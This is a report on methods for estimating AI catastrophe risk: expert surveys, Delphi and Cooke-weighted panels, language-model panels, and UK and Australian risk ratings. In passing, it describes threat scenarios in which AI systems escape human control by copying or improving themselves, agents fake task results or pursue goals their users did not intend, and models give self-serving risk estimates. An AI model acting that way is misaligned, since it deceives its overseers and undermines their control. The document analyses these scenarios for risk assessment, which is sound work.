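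The doubt about expertise is much harder to answer. Machine-learning researchers know how models work, but a probability of extinction also depends on weapons, disease, politics and how well societies recover, and few of them study any of these. The sample may even have too few experts on the most advanced models. Portfolio reports that staff of the leading companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies publish less and less at the venues on the list. Dietterich doubted that most respondents were doing a careful risk analysis. Grace largely concedes this and says people should treat the answers as rough estimates. She defends the survey by saying that people used to claim nobody working in AI was worried, and that the survey disproved this.

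It did, and even a badly skewed sample of 2,778 would be enough for that purpose. A national risk rating needs different evidence, because the survey asked respondents about all of humanity, usually with no deadline, and about an outcome far worse than anything in a typical risk register.

### A survey of security professionals

The Institute for Security and Technology's survey, published in September 2026, comes closer to a government's concerns. The institute sought people with significant experience in fields such as cybersecurity, intelligence, military planning and weapons of mass destruction. Of the 111 who completed it between 30 April and 15 July, 87% had worked for the US government or still did, with a median of ten years' service. They answered more than 70 questions, some open-ended, so the researchers learned some of the reasoning behind the answers, which a purely numerical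 survey would miss.

When asked to rank threats to national security, 72% of respondents put deliberate misuse by adversaries in their top three, 51% chose automated disinformation, and 39% chose people gradually ceding decisions to AI. The weaknesses they saw in the country's defences were mostly institutional, such as slow response (59%) and the legal framework (48%). Nearly all (96%) said that a human must make any decision to use nuclear weapons.

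The surveyed experts' median probability that AI would operate outside human control within ten years was 33%. The middle half of their answers ran from 15% to 75%, so they were closer to disagreement than to consensus. Although 87% gave loss of control at least a 10% chance, only about a quarter gave a global catastrophe caused by AI by 2050 the same chance. If the same people answered both questions, more than 60% of them gave loss of control at least a 10% chance but gave a global catastrophe less than that, even over a longer period. An official who read only the 33% median could easily miss this difference.

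Among respondents who answered both questions, 61% put the risk of catastrophe "at or above" the level they considered acceptable. Elsewhere in the same publication, Institute for Security and Technology researchers write that most experts believe the risk already exceeds their threshold. The 61% figure doesn't establish this, because it includes people whose estimate equalled their threshold, such as someone who estimated the risk at 1% and would accept 1%.

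Anyone who quotes these results should also name the sponsor, the Future of Life Institute. In October 2025, the month the project began, it published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that this can be done safely. The Institute for Security and Technology says that its supporters do not determine its conclusions. In the foreword, it says it chose the sample size to keep the audience from being "overly biased in either direction", but a larger sample does not reduce that kind of bias.

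The group is also too small to support many comparisons. Even with random selection, a result near 50% would have a margin of error of about nine percentage points. For a subgroup of 25 nuclear specialists, the margin would be about 20 points.

Security professionals have expertise that machine-learning researchers lack. They know which adversaries would want a capability, how a crisis between nuclear powers escalates, and how long an agency takes to respond to a warning. Their answers on slow response probably deserve more weight than any figure from AI Impacts. Although 93% of the respondents had worked on AI policy, risk or strategy, they mostly rely on AI specialists to judge whether a future model will evade its developers' controls. Their careers watching adversaries may also make them quicker to see adversaries as the main problem. The respondents were mainly Americans, so a smaller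 country that buys its AI from abroad would need to ask its own officials.

### Checking the phrase "most experts believe"

In October 2026 the news site Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers. Playtech's Romanian story *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports the results. Someone could use them to write, "Most experts believe that self-improving AI will endanger humanity within five years." A reader should first ask who the experts are. The researchers polled had published or contributed to papers on AI, including preprints, so they may know a great deal about training models and little about emergencies. The reader should then check how the pollsters found them and how many others declined.

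The exact wording of the question also matters. Cybernews asked how plausible it was that a system able to improve itself would pose a major risk to humanity in the next five years. Respondents could call this plausible without thinking it probable or expecting actual harm. It also matters how the writer arrived at "most", since there is a majority here only if the 30.4% who answered "very plausible" are combined with the 33.3% who answered "somewhat plausible".

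Experts may also agree because they have read the same papers. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports an extreme case, in which 241 language models were asked AI Impacts' general question. The median estimate was 10%, and nine tenths of the estimates fell between 3.5% and 15.8%, a far narrower range than among human experts. The paper warns that the models were probably echoing their training data, which includes published surveys of experts.

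Finally, a reader should check when the fieldwork was done, who sponsored the survey, and whether the period and territory match the claim. A fair version of the sentence about the Cybernews poll would be: "Of about 100 AI researchers polled in October 2026, 30% thought it very plausible, and another 33% somewhat plausible, that self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years."

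## Eliciting probabilities from an expert panel

Assessors cannot use a phrase like "somewhat plausible" in a calculation. Structured expert elicitation gives them probabilities instead, but it is slow and expensive. According to *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026), a three-round study typically takes three to four months, and the specialists may charge several hundred dollars an hour.

Nuclear regulators have long considered expert panels worth the expense. For a 1990 assessment of severe accidents at five American power plants, several hundred experts spent years estimating hundreds of quantities. US guidance on earthquake hazards at nuclear sites also sets strict rules for the most thorough studies. Experts must examine the data and competing models, cover the full range of technically defensible interpretations, and document their reasons, while a separate peer-review panel follows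 the work throughout. A panel on AI catastrophe can copy this procedure, but it has far less data than nuclear experts, who can draw on earthquake records and failure rates for pumps and valves.

### Running a panel

The organisers start by defining the event so precisely that a stranger could later judge whether it had happened. "AI causes a catastrophe" is too vague. A better version might be: "Between 1 January 2027 and 31 December 2031, a single event kills at least 1,000 people in this country within 60 days, and an official inquiry finds that it would not have happened without an AI system." This wording excludes harms that build up slowly, so the organisers need to decide whether that is what they want. They should also name someone to rule on the question if no inquiry reports in time, and tell the experts what to assume about future laws and safeguards.

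Everyone then receives the same briefing, with past frequencies, incident reports, test results and the best arguments on both sides. A briefing can mislead a panel if its figures are wrong. At SaferAI, a research organisation, Murray, Barrett and colleagues ran a small test of whether an expert would notice false figures (*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, 2025). They sent a cybersecurity expert twelve probabilities to review, three of which they had falsified along with the supporting reasons. He objected to all three. The result is encouraging, but the test involved only one expert, and his field has plenty of past attacks to compare against.

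Before any discussion, each expert privately gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value and a best estimate. Thinking about the extremes makes people consider how they might be wrong. A range for a probability needs explaining, since the event will either happen or not. An answer of "2%, but anywhere from 0.5% to 10%" means the expert's best estimate is 2%, and better information could plausibly lower it to 0.5% or raise it to 10%.

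The organisers then share the estimates and reasons without names. Suppose one expert answers 0.1% because hospitals can run their equipment by hand, and another answers 10% because she assumed they couldn't. She now has a good reason to lower her estimate. But people also move towards the middle just because others gave different answers, so the organisers should keep the first estimates and ask everyone who changes an answer to explain why. If the estimates move closer together and nobody can point to a new argument, the experts have probably conformed to the group without learning anything.

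### Delphi, IDEA and Cooke's classical model

Researchers at RAND developed the Delphi method in the 1950s. The experts never have to meet. A facilitator collects their answers, circulates an anonymous summary and asks for revisions. This repeats until the answers settle or the planned rounds are over. Anonymity keeps a famous professor from dominating the panel, but misunderstandings take longer to clear up in writing.

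In the IDEA protocol, short for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate", experts first estimate alone, then discuss the results as a group, then estimate alone again. The facilitator combines the second set of estimates, and the experts don't have to agree. Murray and colleagues used a version of the protocol for AI-assisted cyber attacks and also asked each expert how confident they were that the true value lay inside their range. They brought in superforecasters, generalists with strong records in forecasting tournaments, to question the experts' reasoning. A national panel on AI would benefit from this kind of discussion, because a hospital planner could ask an AI researcher directly what a model can do.

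Delphi and IDEA panels usually give everyone's final answer equal weight. Cooke's classical model gives more weight to experts who do well on seed questions, whose answers the analysts know and the experts don't. *Anticipated impacts of Brexit scenarios on UK food prices* (2019) used this method to combine experts' private estimates of how much the price of each type of food would change. Since the model is mainly a rule for combining answers, a team could also apply it after a Delphi or IDEA discussion.

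*A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (Williams, Wilson and Wilson, 2020) explains that each expert's weight depends on two scores. The calibration score is high if the true answers fall inside the expert's ranges about as often as they should, and the information score is high if the ranges are narrow. Analysts multiply the two, so an expert can't earn a high weight by giving ranges so wide that they are useless or so narrow that they are usually wrong.

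In a common version, experts give three values for each seed question. They think there is a 5% chance that the truth lies below the first, a 50% chance that it lies below the second and a 95% chance that it lies below the third. These values create four intervals, which should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true answers. If pᵢ is the share that should fall in interval i, sᵢ is the share that does, and n is the number of questions, the calibration score is

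C = P(χ²₃ ≥ 2n Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ/pᵢ)),

where χ²₃ is a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom. The score is roughly the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance.

Suppose that Anna and Ben each answer ten seed questions. Nine true answers fall inside Anna's ranges, five below her middle value and four above it, and the tenth is above her top value. Her calibration score is about 0.68. Only four true answers fall inside Ben's ranges, two on each side of his middle value, while three fall below his ranges and three above. His calibration score is about 0.002. Even if Ben's narrower ranges earn him twice Anna's information score, she receives more than 99% of the weight. *Aggregating predictions from experts* (2019), a review of such methods, describes how analysts can also set a minimum score and ignore everyone below it.

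Cooke and his colleague Louis Goossens compared these weights with simple alternatives on 45 past cases. Performance weights scored higher than equal weights in 44 cases, and higher than both equal weights and the single best expert in 27. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) objects that Cooke and Goossens judged the results by the same formula that sets the weights, and used the same seed questions to set and test them, which could bias the comparison toward performance weights.

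In 2017 Abigail Colson and Cooke answered the second objection by using some of the seed questions to set the experts' weights and the others to test them. Performance weights did better overall than equal weights in 26 of 33 studies, because they produced much narrower ranges, though equal weights were somewhat better calibrated. This is decent evidence for the method, but weaker than a result of 44 out of 45. The calibration formula also treats seed questions as independent, which they may not be if, for example, five of them concern the same power grid. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026) proposes a correction.

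For a panel on AI catastrophe, the hard part is finding suitable seed questions. Analysts could ask how many hospitals lost access to their computer systems in cyberattacks last year, or how a new model scored on a test whose results the panel hasn't seen. Good answers would show that an expert knows the present situation and can judge the limits of that knowledge. Nobody knows how well this skill carries over to estimating the probability of an event that has never happened.

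### Combining five answers

Suppose five experts put the chance of the defined event at 0.1%, 1%, 2%, 10% and 50%. Their mean is 12.6% and their median is 2%. A third way to combine the answers is the geometric mean of their odds. The odds of an event with probability p are p/(1 − p), so the five answers become odds of about 0.001, 0.0101, 0.0204, 0.111 and 1. Multiplying these and taking the fifth root gives odds of about 0.0297, which is a probability of 0.0297/1.0297, or about 2.9%.

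The table shows how each result would change if the most worried expert dropped out, or if the least worried one answered "one in a million" instead of 0.1%.

| Rule | All five answers | Without the 50% answer | With one in a million instead of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 12.6% | 3.3% | 12.6% |
| Median | 2% | 1.5% | 2% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 2.9% | 1.2% | 0.7% |

As with survey answers, one very worried expert dominates the mean, while the mean hardly changes if the least worried expert gives a probability a thousand times lower. The geometric mean of odds reacts strongly to changes in either the highest or the lowest answer, and a single answer of 0% would make it zero. The median is the most stable here.

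Each rule has a reasonable defence. If the five experts hold rival theories and each is equally likely to be right, the mean is the correct probability. The geometric mean of odds handles new evidence consistently, because if a new incident doubles everyone's odds, the combined odds double too. The median suits an organiser who suspects that one or two people misread the question. An organiser can't defend choosing among the rules after seeing the answers, because 12.6% and 2% could lead to quite different policies. The organiser should therefore fix the rule before the first round and publish all five answers beside the result. A minister who reads "about 2%, with answers from 0.1% to 50%" can see that the panel disagreed widely, which wouldn't be clear from the 2% alone.

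### The MIT and University of Queensland study

The largest recent exercise of this kind on AI is *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a Delphi study that researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland published in June 2026. Its 272 experts came from 37 countries. Panellists needed at least two years of relevant work or three substantial contributions to research on AI governance and risk. The team invited 826 people from its own database and through referrals, and 163 of them took part. The other panellists, roughly 100 people, came through a public self-nomination form or professional networks. Only nine panellists said they worked for a leading AI company, and twelve for a government.

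The three rounds took place in September, October and November 2025. In the later rounds, panellists saw charts of everyone's answers and anonymous comments, along with AI-written summaries. In total, 214 people (79%) completed all three rounds. That is a good rate for such a long questionnaire, but the 58 dropouts matter if their views differed from those of the people who stayed.

Panellists rated only the risks they felt qualified to judge, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for a lack of transparency in AI systems. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over five years, from negligible to catastrophic. This format is sensible because it lets panellists give disaster a small chance without predicting it. They did this for two scenarios. In "business as usual", organisations and governments add no new safeguards against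 AI risks. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks.

The table gives the mean probability of catastrophic harm by 2030 for the five risks with the highest average severity. "Dangerous capabilities" covers AI abilities that could cause mass harm through misuse, accident or a system pursuing the wrong goals. "Competitive dynamics" means developers or countries racing each other.

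| Risk | Business as usual (95% interval) | Pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% (16.9–26.4%) | 12% |
| Weapons and cyber attacks | 21.0% (15.1–27.5%) | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% (12.1–24.8%) | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% (12.0–21.6%) | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% (8.9–18.1%) | 5–10% |

Of the 18 risks that reached 10% under business as usual, five stayed above 10% with mitigations, including environmental harm (12%) and inequality and unemployment (11%). None of the 24 fell below 5%. The panellists evidently thought that ordinary precautions would help a lot without making anything safe. But the team described the mitigations in a single sentence, so one expert may have imagined voluntary testing and another strict licensing. The intervals show only how much the panel's average might vary with a different selection of similar experts,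 and they would be narrow even if a large panel were confidently wrong.

The threshold for "catastrophic" is the biggest obstacle to using these figures. A harm could meet it in any of ten ways, including deaths, financial losses, "authoritarian lock-in" and a global loss of privacy. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* acknowledges that these may not be equally bad. After a pilot, the team also raised the financial threshold from $10 billion to $100 billion, because some risks already caused more than $10 billion of damage a year. This left a gap between "severe" and "catastrophic", so a $50 billion loss now fits neither category.

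A panellist could also reach the $100 billion threshold without imagining a disaster. Some added up losses across the economy in their written comments, and fraud that cost the world $20 billion a year would reach the threshold in five years. Another panellist asked whether to count all the harm from a flawed AI system or only the harm beyond what people would have suffered without it. The two readings could produce very different answers.

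News coverage omitted most of this. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reported that experts saw one-in-five odds of dangerous AI weapons abilities or of harm "that could kill millions". The panel did not estimate the chance of millions of deaths separately from the other kinds of catastrophe, so nobody can derive that probability from the published averages.

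The researchers acknowledge other weaknesses. Their panellists were specialists in AI risk with no proven record of accurate forecasting, and people who volunteer to rate AI risks may be more worried than their colleagues. About 79% of the panel came from Europe or North America. The panellists disagreed most about the probability of catastrophe, the figure that made headlines. Forecasting tournaments have produced estimates of only 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030, though for a far worse event that kills around 800 million people.

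In the MIT Sloan press release *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026), co-author Neil Thompson says that risks at this level would be intolerable in nuclear power and aviation. He is right about those industries' standards, but their engineers can check many of their probabilities against failure records, while the MIT figures summarise beliefs, as the study notes. MIT's website for the project, *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, also attributes policy implications to the experts, including enforceable rules for developers. The panel did rate developers and governments as the most responsible for addressing the risks, but the team never asked the experts which measures would work.

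The study is more useful for comparing risks than for estimating the chance of any one risk, and even the comparison is rough. The five highest average severities ranged only from 3.44 to 3.49 on a five-point scale. Overreliance on AI ranked twentieth for severity but eighth when all the panellists picked their three greatest concerns. Officials could reasonably conclude that weapons, cyber attacks and concentration of power deserve attention, but the panel judged harm to the whole world, so they could not put 21% in a national risk register.

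### What eighteen separate risks imply

Estimates from one panel should make sense together as well as separately. If 18 risks each have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe and are independent, the chance of avoiding all of them is 0.9 multiplied by itself 18 times, or about 15%. The chance of at least one catastrophe in five years is then

1 − 0.9¹⁸ ≈ 85%.

The risks are not independent, though. If an AI system helps someone build a biological weapon, that could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons, and a race between developers might have led to the system's release. Suppose the 18 risks each have a 10% probability and form six groups of three, and the three in each group always occur together. The chance of at least one catastrophe then falls to 1 − 0.9⁶, or about 47%. If all 18 always occurred together, it would be 10%. With the study's actual figures, it can't be lower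 than 21.5%, because dangerous capabilities alone have that probability.

The researchers did not ask for this overall probability. MIT Sloan advises against combining the figures into one, which is sensible because the data are compatible with any answer from about 20% to nearly 100%. Still, a reader who finds 18 separate risks of 10% alarming is already combining them informally. Thompson does much the same when he says the number of high ratings points to a deeply concerning overall picture.

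A future panel could check whether its members' answers are coherent by also asking each member for the chance of at least one catastrophe. Someone who gives 10% to each of 18 risks but only 15% overall must think the risks overlap almost completely. The facilitator can ask whether they believe that, and if they don't, one of the answers has to change. People often give higher probabilities when a question splits an event into vivid parts, so the separate figures may be the ones to lower. But an overall chance of 85%, which is what 18 independent risks of 10% would imply, may not be absurd if ordinary fraud can count as catastrophic once losses reach $100 billion.

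### Splitting a scenario into steps

Analysts can ask about each step that leads to a disaster instead of asking for the probability of the disaster itself. Nuclear engineers did this on a large scale in the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, which broke a reactor accident into the failures that would have to happen first. Murray and colleagues adapted the idea to AI. They choose a scenario, divide it into steps, estimate the risk without AI, and select tests that measure relevant AI abilities. Experts then estimate how much a model with given test results would help an attacker, and a computer combines the estimates.

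For a cyber attack, the basic calculation is

expected annual damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success.

Suppose 50 criminal groups each try four attacks a year, and each attack has four steps that must all succeed, each with a 50% chance. One attack in 16 succeeds, or 12.5 a year, and at $2 million each the damage is $25 million. If AI raises the chance of success at every step to 60%, about 26 attacks succeed each year and the damage roughly doubles, to about $52 million. A panel that estimated 60% for every step when the true figure was 50% would therefore double its estimate of the damage without noticing.

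To estimate the effect of AI, the experts look at tasks from a benchmark, a standard set of problems for testing models. For each of about five tasks, they assume that the task is the hardest one a model can reliably solve, and estimate the chance that a criminal group with that model could, for example, write a certain kind of malware. Their estimates give a curve that links test scores to risk. A computer then draws at random from the experts' ranges many times to produce a range for the damage. It takes all the values in each draw from the same expert, to avoid mixing an optimist's view of one step with a pessimist's view of the next.

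The main advantage of breaking an estimate into steps is that anyone can see which step most affects the result. If nearly every route to catastrophe depends on stealing a password, better passwords may be more useful than another year of debate about the total probability. Critics can also dispute one step's estimate without rejecting the rest, which they can't do when an expert gives only a total of "10%".

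Some of the serious doubts about these models come from the people who build them. Murray co-wrote *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop with 22 experts. One problem is that the steps depend on each other. Multiplying the probabilities works only if each expert assumes that all the earlier steps have succeeded, which is easy to forget. An attacker who has got through three defences is probably skilled, and so has a better than average chance against the fourth. Modelling such links explicitly soon becomes unmanageable, since five quantities form ten pairs and ten form 45.

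Another problem is that there are too many possible scenarios to model. Murray and colleagues counted 560 combinations of attacker, target and method in their cyber examples alone, and could model only a few. Jackson and colleagues report that many current models may therefore give a lower bound on the risk. That holds only if the estimates for the chosen scenarios aren't too high. The models also tend to assume that defenders don't adapt, although real defenders respond within hours. Adding more detail can help with this but requires more guesses, and some workshop participants worried that it would give a false sense of accuracy.

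Loss of control is harder to model than crime. Analysts can start a ransomware model from thousands of past attacks by people who had no AI, but they have no such baseline for an AI system that escapes its developers' control. Asking experts about each step is still worthwhile because it shows which steps nobody understands, but if the probabilities for eight steps are guesses, the overall probability calculated by multiplying them is also a guess.

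Workshop participants broadly agreed that governments will need several models. One model might estimate the annual damage at $10 million and another at $1 billion, while the same safeguard reduces the damage most in both. That shared result may matter more than either estimate to a government deciding where to spend money.

### Panels of language models

Few people understand both AI and the field where the harm would occur. For *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine accepted. Completing one risk model can take an expert up to a month of part-time work, and the project needed thousands of estimates. The team therefore also tried using a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, in place of human experts. They wrote five fictional expert profiles, asked the model to answer as each of them, and had one human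 expert look for implausible results.

Lorenz and Fritz tested this idea more thoroughly by running a whole Delphi process with language models as both panellists and facilitator. Since nobody can check a probability of catastrophe, they used questions with known answers. They hid one AI agent's success rate on a cybersecurity benchmark and asked the simulated panel to estimate it from the other agents' results. Panels using GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 were wrong by about 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 to 20 points for guessing the average of the other agents. When the researchers removed the names of the agents and benchmarks, the panels lost most of their accuracy, which suggests they had relied on relevant knowledge and not just number patterns.

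The panels were much worse at judging their own uncertainty. The true value fell inside the simulated experts' ranges only 39% to 80% of the time, depending on the benchmark. Predicting how a known type of agent will score on a known type of test is also much easier than predicting a national disaster.

Comparisons between simulated and human experts are less reassuring than they first appear. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), two human panels estimated how much AI would help someone develop malware, and their answers differed by an average of 16.6 points. GPT-5.1's answers were on average within 5 points of the first panel's but far from the second's, and nobody knows which panel was right. Lorenz and Fritz also repeated a well-known study of sea-level rise with simulated panels. For 2050 with high warming, these panels expected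 melting ice sheets to add about 65 millimetres, roughly half of the human experts' 120.

Five simulated experts also provide fewer than five independent opinions. In one test, different profiles on the same model gave first answers that differed by only 2.4 points, and feedback reduced the gap to 0.5. Using a different model for the same profile made a larger difference, 4.8 points, and feedback barely reduced it. By the formula for correlated experts, five panellists whose errors have a correlation of 0.9 are worth about 1.1 independent ones. A panel that mixes models from several companies should do better, though such models learn from much of the same text. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) applied Cooke's weights to groups of models and found the weights most helpful when some models were unreliable. Weighting can reduce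 the influence of a bad model but can't correct a mistake that all the models share.

In the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe, some participants were uneasy about using AI to estimate the dangers of AI. A model's training data may contain the same published risk estimates that a government wants to check, and a more capable future model might give answers that serve its own goals. Ministers may also find it hard to defend a decision based on the opinions of five fictional experts.

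A safer use for simulated panels is to test the questions before real experts see them. In one ransomware exercise, Lorenz and Fritz stated that 30% of victims pay, with an average payment of $550,000 among those who do. They wanted estimates of the amount paid by victims who pay, but four of the five simulated experts in each panel started from the average over all victims, about $165,000. The researchers found the mistake by reading the written reasoning, reworded the question and ran it again, and most of the gap with the human estimates disappeared. A human panel that had made the same mistake would have needed another round.

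## Turning expert judgements into a national risk rating

Once a panel has given a probability, officials still have to compare AI with floods, pandemics and power cuts. British officials do this by scoring each risk for likelihood and impact and placing it on a grid. They first write a reasonable worst-case scenario, which is a severe but plausible version of the risk that leaves out highly unlikely extremes, and then score only that scenario.

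A risk's rating depends heavily on how officials write the scenario. In the pandemic scenario of the UK Government's *National Risk Register* (2025), half the population falls ill and 2.5% of those people die, for a total of up to 840,000 deaths. Officials assume that nothing the government or the public does slows the disease. A milder pandemic would be more likely and less deadly, so the likelihood and impact scores only make sense together if both describe the same pandemic.

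The department responsible for a risk estimates the chance that the scenario will happen at least once in five years. For malicious risks, such as terrorism, the period is two years because those threats change faster. Analysts weigh what attackers want to do against their abilities and the weaknesses of their targets. The table shows the scoring bands for likelihood and impact, using deaths and economic cost as examples of the latter.

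| Score | Likelihood | Deaths | Economic cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 0.2% | 1–8 | Millions of pounds |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | 9–40 | Tens of millions |
| 3 | 1–5% | 41–200 | Hundreds of millions |
| 4 | 5–25% | 201–1,000 | Billions |
| 5 | Over 25% | Over 1,000 | Tens of billions |

Officials also score effects on essential services, public behaviour, security, the environment and international relations, and combine everything into one impact score. The likelihood bands are wide, but the method of combining experts' estimates can still change which band a risk falls into. For example, the five imaginary experts put the chance of an AI disaster with at least 1,000 deaths at between 0.1% and 50%. Their median of 2% would score 3 for likelihood, while their mean of 12.6% would score 4.

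Experts then challenge the department's scores. They clarify the evidence, point out uncertainties and help to make impact scores consistent. Internal guidance published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) lists ten expert groups, on subjects such as cyber security, essential services and behavioural science, but none on AI. The department fills in the spreadsheet, so an interviewee's probability estimate affects the rating only if officials decide to use it.

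Ratings can change a great deal even when no disaster has occurred. In the 2025 edition, a failure of the drinking water supply had the lowest impact score, 1. In the 2026 edition it scores 5, because further analysis showed much larger effects on essential services than officials had expected. Engineers understand water networks far better than anyone understands advanced AI, so a first rating for an AI disaster could easily be just as wrong.

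In January 2021, the Cabinet Office asked for an outside review of the method. The Royal Academy of Engineering's *Building resilience* sets out the lessons from that review and draws on 17 case studies, including how Shell and the operator of Britain's electricity grid plan for several possible futures. The academy advised risk assessors to consider a range of scenarios, trace how one failure could cause others, and review each risk when circumstances change instead of at fixed intervals. The academy says the government adopted many of its specific recommendations in the next assessment. Officials now update entries as evidence changes, and write extra scenarios for a risk if those scenarios would need very different plans.

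The academy also wanted decisions to depend more on impact and preparedness and less on likelihood. This is attractive for AI, where likelihood is the least well-supported estimate. A hospital needs a plan for two weeks without computers whether the chance is 1% or 10%. But officials still need at least a rough idea of which scenarios are more likely, because they can imagine one with over 1,000 deaths for almost any powerful technology and can't prepare for them all.

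### AI in the newest edition

The UK government lists 87 standalone risks and eight linked scenarios in the 2026 edition. AI has no place of its own on the grid because it is a chronic risk, meaning one that is long-lasting and affects many systems at once. The government explained in the previous edition that probability and impact ratings work less well for chronic risks. The government studies these risks by exploring possible futures and how systems interact.

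An expert's view that AI makes cyber attacks faster and easier can therefore change the rating of an existing entry. It could also affect "digital resilience failure", a new entry that draws on the global IT outage of July 2024. But an expert's estimate of the probability that an AI system will escape control does not obviously fit under any entry.

Treating AI as a chronic risk suits the two examples in the 2025 edition, increased misinformation and a loss of economic competitiveness, but it suits loss of control less well. If AI agents shut down hospital networks, that would be a sudden emergency, like the acute risks on the grid. It wouldn't matter if the agents came from a foreign company, because the register already includes disasters that begin abroad, such as a radiation leak from an overseas nuclear site.

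### Australia's stress test

Australia has no national risk assessment. In August 2025 the charity Good Ancestors applied British methods to AI risk in Australia through its AI Legislation Stress Test, which surveyed 64 experts in AI, public policy, cybersecurity, national security and law. Good Ancestors' *Horizon 2* (2025), a submission to a government consultation on cybersecurity, sets out the definitions and results.

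The experts judged how likely each of five threats was to cause "moderate" or greater harm in Australia within five years. The threshold for moderate harm was about nine deaths, 18 casualties or A$20 million in economic cost. They separately judged how severe the harm could be if it occurred, and whether current government measures were adequate.

| Threat | Meaning | Gave moderate harm at least a 55% chance | Thought it could kill 41 or more, or cost A$200 million | Called current measures inadequate |
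|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unreliable agents | An AI agent bungles its task or fakes the result | 71% | 48% | 78% |
| Unauthorised actions | An agent competently pursues a goal its user did not intend | 47% | 43% | 80% |
| Open-weight misuse | Someone removes the safeguards from a published model | 52% | 67% | 86% |
| Dangerous capabilities | A model gives people access to skills such as making weapons | 33% | 77% | 84% |
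| Loss of control | A model escapes human control, for instance by copying or improving itself | 18% | 74% | 93% |

The percentages in the table are shares of experts, not probabilities of harm. *AI's national‑security risks are falling through the gaps* (2025), an article in The Strategist by the people who ran the test, puts the probability of dangerous capabilities at 40–50% over five years and of loss of control at 10–20%. These ranges look like the answer bands chosen by the median expert, so they don't show how much the panel disagreed. Almost one expert in five gave loss of control a chance of at least 55%.

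The threshold for harm, A$20 million, is very low. An AI agent could reach it by deleting a few important company databases, without hurting anyone, so the 71% probability for unreliable agents is not a forecast of disaster. The threats also overlap, as the MIT panel's risks did, so adding the five probabilities would count some harms more than once.

The five-year period also departs from the British method for dangerous capabilities, which mainly concern attackers. British analysts would use two years. If the risk is steady, a 45% chance over five years becomes

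1 − 0.55^(2/5) ≈ 21%

over two years. The threat would then score 4 for likelihood instead of 5. If the risk grows as AI improves, the figure for the first two years would be lower still.

### The experts and the organisers

*As Government Splits on AI Rules, New Report Reveals Critical Gaps* (2025), a press release from Australians for AI Safety, describes the panel as coming from "top universities, law firms and AI labs". It doesn't explain how the organisers found these people or how many others they invited. Of the three outside contributors it quotes, two work on AI safety or governance and one is a philosopher, so they may know less about how many Australians an attack would kill.

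The organisation that defined the threats and surveyed the experts also argued for the remedy, and it had a clear position before it began. Good Ancestors Policy's *Inquiry into Artificial Intelligence (AI) in New South Wales* (2023), a submission to the state parliament, described the charity as "dedicated to reducing existential risk". The charity also helps to organise Australians for AI Safety and has called for a national AI safety institute, for example in Good Ancestors' *New GPT-5 Launch Exposes Australia’s AI Safety Deficit*. The stress test's own report recommended an Australian AI Act.

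According to the press release, 42% of experts estimated that dangerous capabilities would kill over 1,000 Australians a year, or cost over A$20 billion, unless the government regulates effectively. But the experts were asked how bad the harm could be *if* it occurred. Readers of the press release could easily conclude that 42% expected this many deaths.

The organisers made their method, definitions and scenarios available for regulators and security agencies to reuse. An agency could put the same questions to a panel it chose itself and see whether the answers differ.

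### Comparing loss of control with a pandemic

Using the British assessment as a benchmark, the organisers wrote in The Strategist that loss of control was comparable to pandemics in likelihood and consequence. This claim is tested in the table.

| | Loss of control in Australia | Pandemic in Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Event behind the likelihood | Any loss of control that kills about nine people or costs A$20 million | A pandemic that makes up to half the population ill |
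| Likelihood | 10–20% | 5–25% |
| Period | Five years | Five years |
| Severity | Over 1,000 deaths or A$20 billion, in the middle expert's view | Up to 840,000 deaths |

The British and Australian estimates cover matching periods but describe different events and severities. British officials estimate the likelihood of the worst-case pandemic itself. The Australian experts estimated the likelihood of any harm above a low threshold, and the organisers then paired that figure with the severity of a much worse outcome. Similarly, combining the chance of a flood that kills nine people with the damage from a flood that kills thousands would make flooding look far more dangerous than it is.

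Suppose an expert gives loss of control a 15% chance of causing at least moderate harm, and thinks one such event in ten would kill over 1,000 people. The chance of a catastrophic loss of control is then 1.5%, which scores 3 on the British scale, while the pandemic scores 4. If the expert thinks nine in ten would be that deadly, the chance is 13.5% and the scores match. The comparison could be right, but the survey can't confirm this because it did not ask experts to divide their probability among the levels of harm. It found that 54% of them thought the harm could be catastrophic, but that is again a share of experts, not a probability.

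The top category, a score of 5, also has no upper limit. A pandemic as bad as the British scenario would kill about 350,000 people in a country of 28 million, roughly Australia's population. It would get the same score as an event that killed 1,000, the category's minimum.

Even the labels differ. Nine to 40 deaths is "moderate" in the stress test but "limited" on the British scale, where "moderate" starts at 41. A British official who read only the summary would imagine a worse event than the experts did.

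The organisers also wrote that all five AI threats exceed traditional dangers such as terrorist attacks on public transport. In the 2025 edition, the UK Government put the chance of such attacks at 5–25% over two years. If the risk is constant, a 10–20% chance of loss of control over five years is about 4–9% over two years. Loss of control would then be no more likely than such an attack, so the organisers' claim has to depend on severity.

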